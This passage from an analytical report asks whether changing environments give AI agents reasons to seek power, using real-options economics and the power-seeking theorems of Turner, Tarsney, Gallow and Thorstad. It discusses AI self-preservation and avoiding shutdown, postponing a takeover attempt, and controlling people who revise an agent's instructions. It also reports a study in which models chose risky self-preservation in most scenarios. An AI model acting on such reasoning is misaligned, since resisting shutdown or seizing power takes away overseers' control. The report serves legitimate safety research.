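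An action that leads to more power is not always the best one for most goals. In another of their environments, one move leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and another to one with a power of 0.67. But the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the others. As with investment, the value of having options is a different measure from the chance of acting to keep them.

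The paper has another result that needs less symmetry and applies to an agent whose only goal is a high average reward over the long run. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state if there are others in which it could stay. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possible futures. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

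Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to agents that do not choose optimally. The extension depends on whether changing a parameter can redirect the agent's choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the example of a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1 and otherwise chooses B. The procedure optimises nothing, but five of the six numbers lead to B. The result doesn't cover a procedure that chooses A whatever the number. Turner also proves that the share of parameter settings that lead an agent to seek power grows with the amount of power at stake.

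### What the theorem holds fixed

The original theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in and chooses optimally, and transition probabilities that never change. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can only partly observe most real tasks and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the theorem also requires the agent's goal to be a discounted sum of rewards for each state. He instead uses decision trees and allows any ranking of their final outcomes, but the chance events in his trees also have probabilities set in advance.

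The agent in the left-right example knows its goal and its surroundings. Under most reward functions, the state it wants is in the right room, so it goes right. It learns nothing on the way, so its quasi-option value, the gain from learning, is zero. Only an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal is uncertain about which way it will go. "Most" in the theorem therefore refers to the number of reward functions, whereas an investor's probabilities are about future events.

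Transitions can be random in this theory, but randomness doesn't add to an agent's power the way σ adds to the value of an investor's option. If the agent in the right room landed in the upper or lower state by chance at every step, whatever it chose, its power would fall from 0.67 to 0.50, the same as in shutdown. An investor gains from volatility because she sees the new price before she decides, whereas this agent has no control over where it lands. Turner and colleagues add that irregular randomness can make it hard to find the exact copies that their long-run theorem requires.

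The closest equivalent to volatility here is the spread of possible rewards. If each reward could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5 instead of between 0 and 1, the average would still be 0.5, but the power of the lower-right state would rise from 0.67 to 0.83. The agent would still make the same choices, because stretching all rewards by the same factor doesn't change which action is best. In the widget factory, by contrast, a wider range of prices changed the decision because the $800 cost stayed the same.

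Computer scientists have other models for changing dynamics. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the date. One of their examples is a glider in shifting air. This is an ordinary MDP with the date added to the state, but because each date occurs only once, the agent cannot learn future dynamics by trial and error. They assume the agent knows the current transition probabilities and rewards and a limit on how fast these can change, and they have it plan for the worst change within that limit. Other researchers use hidden-mode MDPs, in which the environment switches abruptly between several fixed sets of transition probabilities and rewards, and the agent must infer which set is in force.

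### Two sites that trade places

In a small example constructed for this report, an agent's environment changes at a known rate. One of two sites gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives nothing. Between steps, the sites swap rewards with probability h. The agent knows h, sees immediately which site is good, and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. It starts at the good site. Because the model includes h and the current good site, this is an ordinary MDP with fixed transition and reward rules, even though the reward at each site keeps changing.

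A committed agent can never leave. After t steps, its site is good with a probability of ½ + ½(1 − 2h)^t, since each swap undoes the one before. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

committed agent = 5 + 0.5/(0.1 + 1.8h)

The 5 is half of what a permanently good site would yield, and the second term is the advantage of starting at the good site.

A flexible agent can move at a cost of 1 and still collect that step's reward. It follows the good site, so it earns 1 at every step and expects to pay for a move with probability h at every step after the first. Its total, F, therefore satisfies F = 1 + 0.9(F − h), which gives

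flexible agent = 10 − 9h

The difference between the two totals is the value of flexibility. It equals the discounted number of moves, 9h, multiplied by the net gain from each move, 1/(0.1 + 1.8h) − 1. The fraction is the advantage of being at the good site instead of the bad one if the agent then stays there, and the 1 subtracted from it is the cost of moving.

| Chance of a swap (h) | Committed agent | Flexible agent | Discounted number of moves | Net gain per move | Value of flexibility |
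|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 7.63 | 9.55 | 0.45 | 4.26 | 1.92 |
| 12% | 6.58 | 8.92 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.34 |
| 20% | 6.09 | 8.20 | 1.80 | 1.17 | 2.11 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 0 | 0 |

If the sites never swap, the agent never needs to move, so flexibility has no value. As h, the chance of a swap at each step, rises from zero, the agent needs to move more often and the value of flexibility increases. Each move is also worth less, because the new site will stay good for a shorter time. Above 12 per cent, this loss outweighs the gain from more frequent moves, and the value of flexibility falls. It reaches zero at 50 per cent, where either site is equally likely to be good at the next step, so a move brings 1 now, costs 1 and has no further benefit. It stays at zero above 50 per cent, where the agent should never move because a site that has just turned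 bad will probably be good again at the next step.

The fall depends on the cost of moving. If moves were free, flexibility would be worth more the faster the sites swapped, reaching 4.50 at an h of 50 per cent. If a move cost 3, the value would peak at only 1.02, when h was about 5 per cent, and would disappear once h passed 13 per cent. More change therefore makes flexibility more valuable only as long as the agent can recover the cost of adapting before the next change. The switching-price factory had a similar limit, because news about a price was worth little if the price would soon change again.

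In biology, *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) reports an argument by Stephens that the ability to learn is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. Learning, like moving, has to bring enough benefit to justify the effort before what was learned goes out of date.

The theorem on keeping options open gives the same result for every row of the table. Suppose an agent could choose at the start whether to be committed or flexible, with a separate copy of the sites for each option. The flexible agent can always stay where it is, so it can do anything the committed agent can. If we ignore the costs of moving, the theorem's conditions hold, and flexibility tends to be optimal whether h is zero or 12 per cent. The theorem compares sets of possibilities across goals. It doesn't measure how much an agent with a known goal would gain from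 them, or how that gain changes with h.

### Seeing the change and expecting it

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to the amount of information a decision-maker expects to receive. In the two-site example, if the agent never found out which site was good, even from its own rewards, it would have no reason to move, so flexibility would be worth nothing at any h.

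Even a short delay in learning of a swap makes flexibility less valuable. Suppose the agent learns of a swap only when its payment fails to arrive. It loses a step's income, and the sites may have swapped back by the time it moves. When h is 12 per cent, the delay reduces the value of flexibility from 2.34 to 1.37. When h is above about 24 per cent, the agent should not move at all.

The agent's model must also include the possibility of change, or the agent will have no reason to keep its options open in advance. If it planned with a snapshot, as in Lecarpentier and Rachelson's setting, but did not allow for the law to change, it would assume that today's good site would stay good. It would then place no value on the ability to move, however often the sites swapped. After a swap, it would overvalue moving, expecting a net gain of 9 when the true gain at an h of 12 per cent is 2.16.

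### When the agent can lose its flexibility

Suppose that at every step after the first, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing the ability to move before it can respond to a swap. It now discounts a future move by 0.9 per step for the delay and by another 0.9 per step because it may no longer be able to move. McDonald and Siegel's firm likewise discounts for the chance that its opportunity will vanish.

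With h at 12 per cent, the discounted number of moves falls from 1.08 to 0.51. Each move is still worth 2.16, so flexibility is worth about 1.11 instead of 2.34. Because this danger does not depend on how often the sites swap, flexibility loses 53 per cent of its value at every h, and the peak stays at 12 per cent.

The peak shifts if the changes can destroy the agent's ability to move. Suppose the agent faces no other danger, but half of all swaps also permanently cut the route between the sites. The value of flexibility then peaks at about 0.82, with h at 7 or 8 per cent. More frequent swaps give the agent more occasions to move, but they also cut the route sooner.

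### Flexibility is not the same as delay

The flexible agent starts work at the good site, collects a reward at every step and moves as soon as the sites swap. It keeps its choice of where to work open without ever waiting or giving up income.

Suppose instead that an agent must commit to one site for good but can postpone the choice, earning nothing in the meantime. With h at 12 per cent, committing today is worth 6.58. An agent that waits one step will see which site is good then and have a choice worth 6.58 again, but the delay makes that worth only 5.92 today. Committing at once is better at every h, so the value of waiting is always zero, even where the value of flexibility is 2.34. Waiting is worth nothing, although the choice is irreversible and the future uncertain, because each step's news only replaces the last step's. Bernanke's importers were in the same position when they could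 learn nothing from a cartel's survival about how long it would last.

Waiting becomes valuable under a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose one site is permanently good, but the agent will not know which until the next step. An agent that commits to a site today expects 5, and one that waits expects 9, so the value of waiting is 4. If the agent can instead correct a wrong choice by moving, with a penalty of 1, it no longer has a reason to wait, because picking a site at once is worth 9.05. If the penalty were more than about 1.11, the agent should wait.

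In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis values the two kinds of option separately for one oil project. The project would cost $104 million and is worth $100 million today, so its NPV is −$4 million. In a year it will be worth either $180 million or $60 million. If the company can wait a year to decide, the opportunity is worth $25.07 million, because the company will build only if the project's value rises. If the company must decide now but could later switch the assets to another use, worth $72 million in the bad case, the opportunity is worth $2.67 million, which is enough to justify building at once.

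Trigeorgis measures both options from the NPV of −$4 million, which gives $29.07 million for the right to defer and $6.67 million for the right to switch. But a company that had to decide now, without either right, would turn the project down and lose nothing, so we measure the value of waiting from zero here. On that basis, the right to defer is worth $25.07 million and the right to switch is worth $2.67 million.

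An investment can also be delayed without giving the investor any flexibility, as with the binding contract to build the volatile project. Trigeorgis gives the example of environmental rules that require a firm to invest at a future date. If the oil company had to build in a year, its position would still be worth −$4 million today.

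## Whether a changing environment gives AI agents a reason to seek power

No one can predict everything an AI agent will need over a long period of work, because its tasks may change, its tools may stop working and other agents may get in its way. If it commits early to one course, it may give up something it later needs. So whatever its goal is, it has a reason to keep itself running and to hold money, computing power and access in reserve. These should be worth more to it when its surroundings are less predictable, just as the right to wait is worth more to an investor when volatility is higher. If power means having many options, a changing environment should therefore make agents seek more of it.

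The same premises can also be reassuring, because an agent that values its options will avoid irreversible actions. It may also want to leave people free, since they keep producing discoveries it might one day need. But it can keep its own options open without preserving other people's ability to pursue their goals.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes another way uncertainty can lead an agent to seek power. It considers an idealised agent with unlimited computation that wants to reduce its uncertainty and keep many actions available. Such an agent prefers situations where its actions have more influence over what happens next, and would seek power even without an outside reward for it. The results are mainly conceptual and assume that the agent already gives some probability to the true description of its environment.

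The argument holds only if change makes options more valuable, the agent acts on that value, and the options amount to power over people. In the two-site example, change made options more valuable only while the agent could adapt faster than its surroundings changed.

### What an agent with unknown goals would choose

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first, and may give something up or take a risk to reach it. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra money or computing power comes close to extending the range this way, because it improves the chances of success at most goals.

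Information also widens an agent's range of options if the agent can get it without giving anything up, because the agent can either ignore the news or let its action depend on it. But getting news usually means giving something up. If the widget firm waits a year, it can see whether the price rises before deciding whether to build, but it loses a year's income, so neither waiting nor building now offers everything that the other does.

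In such cases the better choice may depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is one in two instead of one in three.

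Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Power is a better predictor when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since the ability to bring about nearly any outcome is useful for nearly any goal. Where many strong rivals make that impossible and seeking power requires large sacrifices, the theory may predict very little.

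Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. It would tend to preserve its present desires, and to prefer acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices later. A draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, illustrates the preference for more choices with a game. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent most wants one of the last nine, so it will probably wait on the first day.

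This resembles an investor's decision to wait, but the agent already knows which prize it wants. Like the Manhattan landowner, it is waiting for something it can foresee. The example is no evidence that it would wait more often if the prizes became harder to predict.

The preference for leaving less to chance may even count against seeking power in a changing environment. Suppose an agent can choose between two acts whose results are certain and a third that leads to one of four results with equal odds. The third act's expected value is the average strength of four random desires, so it is less likely to be very high. If the strength of each desire follows the same bell curve, the agent has a 28 per cent chance of choosing the third act and a 36 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. So if change makes the results of ambitious plans harder to foresee, it could make an agent less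 likely to adopt them.

A reader of the draft objected that in a more realistic model, where technology and resources give an agent more control later, most random goals would favour gaining them early. Gallow replied that although more plans begin with gaining power, those plans are also less predictable, and could not say which of these opposing effects would be stronger in the reader's example. The reader then pointed out that nearly all the best plans might begin with improving technology, even if, for any two complete plans, each was equally likely to be the better one. The prize game has this structure, since nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

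A preference for more choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. An agent with random desires will usually prefer to play, because more of the possible plans begin with playing.

### Waiting takes nothing from anyone

The widget firm waits by keeping its $800 and watching the price. An AI agent that waited in the same way would put off deleting files or signing contracts until it knew more, which most people would call caution. An attempt to seize power would be hard to undo, and if it failed, people might shut the agent down for good. By Bernanke's rule, a greater risk of regretting the attempt is a reason to postpone it.

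But uncertainty can also make people acquire things. The oil companies that cut their drilling in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for leases. Households also save for emergencies. Suppose a household earns $100 this year and expects $100 next year, interest is zero, and its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its spending. If next year's income is certain, the household saves nothing. If it will be either $150 or $50 with equal odds, the household saves $11, and if it will be $175 or $25, the household saves $23. Average income is the same in each case, so the household saves only because of the uncertainty.

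*Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) extends this to households that don't know how likely the economy is to move from one state to another. If they think that states may not last as long, they see more risk ahead, spend less at first and build up larger reserves. Such a household resembles an AI agent in an unfamiliar environment more closely than McDonald and Siegel's investor does, because the household has to learn how the economy changes.

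The household in the example saves because an extra dollar matters much more to it when it is poor. If it cared only about its average total spending, it would have no reason to save more when its income became less certain. The widget firm, however, does better to wait even if it cares only about averages. So whether uncertainty makes an agent build up reserves depends partly on its goals and on what it gives up to hold those reserves.

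An agent can also hold reserves without leaving others with less. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way.

### Options that nobody guarantees

An investor can wait without doing anything because the law protects her lease. An AI agent's ability to act later depends on people who can switch it off, retrain it or withdraw its access, so it may have to do something to keep its options open. Comparing the agent to a passive investor therefore understates the risk that it will seek power.

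If the agent can't prevent the loss, it may commit sooner, as McDonald and Siegel's firm does when its opportunity might vanish. If it can prevent the loss, it has a reason to give something up for protection. More change strengthens this incentive only up to a point. In the two-site example, an agent with a 10 per cent chance per step of losing the ability to move should give up to 1.01 to remove that danger when the switching rate is 5 per cent, up to 1.23 when it is 12 per cent, and up to 1.11 when it is 20 per cent. It should give up nothing if the sites never swap or if they swap half the time.

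People could also guarantee some of an agent's options, so it would not need power to protect them. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests a commercial version of this with language-model agents. A seller can spend money adapting a product to a buyer's needs, but the buyer may then refuse to pay much. In one test, buyers would pay at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to them. An option to buy at a suitable fixed price protected the seller's investment in every game, but only if the contract ruled out renegotiation.

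AI agents can rely on a contract when its terms are binding. People could guarantee an agent's budget or its access to data without losing control of the agent, but guaranteeing its continued operation would mean giving up the ability to shut it down.

### An agent that can stop the change

An investor cannot stabilize oil prices, and she may not want to. If someone fixed the widget price at $100 forever, the value of the firm's opportunity to invest would fall from $386 to $300, because the firm benefits from a price rise and can decline to build after a fall. However, an agent that already has what it wants could lose it if the environment changes, and may be able to prevent the change.

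In the two-site example, the agent starts at the good site, so it would earn a total of 10 if it could stop the swaps permanently. The table compares that total with what the agent earns otherwise, which shows how much stopping the swaps would be worth.

| Chance of a swap per step (h) | Value of being able to move | Value of stopping the swaps, for an agent that can't move | Value of stopping the swaps, for an agent that can move |
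|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.92 | 2.37 | 0.45 |
| 12% | 2.34 | 3.42 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 3.91 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

As change gets faster, the value of being able to move rises and then falls, but the value of stopping the swaps keeps rising. When change is too fast for the agent to adapt to, its options are worth nothing, and control over the change is worth more than in any other row. This is stronger support for the claim that change encourages power-seeking than the comparison with volatility is. But the incentive comes from the harm change does to the agent, not from any value in waiting.

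The last two columns also show that flexibility can partly replace control. At a switching rate of 12 per cent, an agent that can move would gain less than a third as much from stopping the swaps as one that can't move. Restricting an agent's ability to adapt could therefore give it more reason to control its surroundings.

An agent can control changes in its environment without controlling people, just as a grower can protect tomatoes from the weather by building a greenhouse. The danger that an agent will seek power over people is greater when people cause the changes, for example by revising its instructions or competing with it for resources. Even then, Gallow doubts that a preference for predictability would lead an agent to eliminate humanity. The result of trying might depend heavily on how people responded, which would be hard to predict. A world without people might also give the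 agent fewer choices.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Even if change makes power more useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power is useful from two stronger claims, that many agents would pursue power and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the last claim would support a prediction of catastrophe. Most people would find more money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Gallow makes a related point that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but trying to become one is rarely worth the time and the risk of failure.

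Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues suggests that agents with most goals would avoid shutdown, but does not show that they would try to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown would matter if they were already trying. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that keeping options open need not require taking resources from others, and that "power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve goals, which might include helping people.

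He also questions what we can learn from the number of available states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal, so designers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If that seems absurd because Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will want, and we can also learn little from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

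A changing environment does not fix the argument. However much the states in Dreamland changed, an agent there could keep many options without having any power over people. A defender of the theorem could plausibly reply that real environments, unlike Dreamland, contain many differences that agents are likely to care about. But this reply assumes something about agents' goals, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such assumptions.

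Another objection is that the theorem defines "most" goals using swaps of rewards between states, but training does not assign goals at random. Thorstad compares an agent with a person who helps an old woman across the street. Many rearrangements of that person's values would favour robbing her, but the person was not necessarily lucky to avoid them, because upbringing does not assign values at random either.

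*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work that partly answers this objection. Some researchers have proved results about power-seeking for goals an agent could have learned in training, given certain assumptions about which goals those are. Others have measured incentives to seek power in small simulated worlds. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the most advanced systems treat shutdown as a loss. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying. This is a good reason for caution, but the 50 per cent figure is hypothetical, and the theorems do not provide an estimate of the actual probability.

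Thorstad expects language models to be less prone to extreme behaviour because they understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives. But *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes scenarios that threaten a model's survival, and in a sample of 50, four models that were allowed to answer freely chose risky ways of preserving themselves in 70 to 84 per cent of cases. Answers to written scenarios are weak evidence in both directions, and this test did not vary how uncertain the models were about their future.

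### Do trained systems value options?

The argument also assumes that agents respond to the value of their options, but training may not produce such agents. *The Veto Variable* notes Turner's own argument that trained systems do not optimise reward. A system that earned high rewards in training may have learned habits that worked there, without learning to compare possible futures.

No published experiment seems to have varied how changeable an environment is and measured whether a trained agent delays commitments or keeps more options open. The closest is *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), which tested five language models released in 2025 on a grid game. A model had to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it could see only a small area around itself, and some of what it saw was wrong. It could spend energy to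 see further or to reveal hidden squares. Conditions such as the reliability of its movements could change every 25 steps, and hazards could spread.

Each model played 50 games at each of three grid sizes. Four models succeeded in between 22 and 50 per cent of games, depending on grid size, and the fifth almost always failed. The better models used energy to get information mainly in the first few steps and then almost stopped. An agent that expected further changes would have some reason to keep checking. But each check used energy, and many successful games were short enough to include only one or two changes, so stopping early may have been sensible. The experiment does not show whether the models would have checked more often if conditions had changed faster.

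*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a language model settles on one interpretation of a task early and follows it for the rest of the run. This can prevent the model from using later evidence, even though nothing in the environment forces it to commit.

Robots trained by trial and error can also fail to preserve their options. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object around a table without putting everything back after each attempt. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. In a version with a shelf to catch it, the object left the table just as often, but the arm could always retrieve it. The arm thus showed no sign of avoiding falls more when they were permanent. In a different task, however, a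 system that planned with a learned model of its surroundings eventually found a way past the trap.

Systems can also accumulate resources without weighing uncertainty. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) studied a language model's advice on saving over a lifetime. Simulated people who followed the advice spent less than they earned throughout their working lives and were wealthy by retirement. But when they lost a job and about half of their income, the advice was to cut spending by a similar percentage rather than draw much on their savings. In the economists' model, people barely cut their spending after such a loss, because they drew on money they had saved for it. Nearly a third of the language model's recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests a rule of thumb.

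Language models do better with simple, explicit options. In the trading experiment, they made every decision about whether to exercise the option as game theory predicts, although they played each game only once and had few choices. They had more difficulty with a longer problem in *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which simulates a coding agent choosing its next move in each of 46 situations to finish tasks quickly. A language model choosing the moves itself matched the best table of moves in 54 per cent of situations when it judged quickly and 59 per cent when it reasoned first. Tasks took an average of 33.0 minutes with quick judgments and 32.2 with reasoning, compared with 29.9 using the table.

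The language model was much better at estimating the probabilities than at using them to solve the problem. When it only estimated the probabilities and an ordinary program solved the Bellman equation, tasks again took 29.9 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. A system that does not value its options well by itself could therefore do so with the help of a short program, supplied by its designers or written by the system itself.
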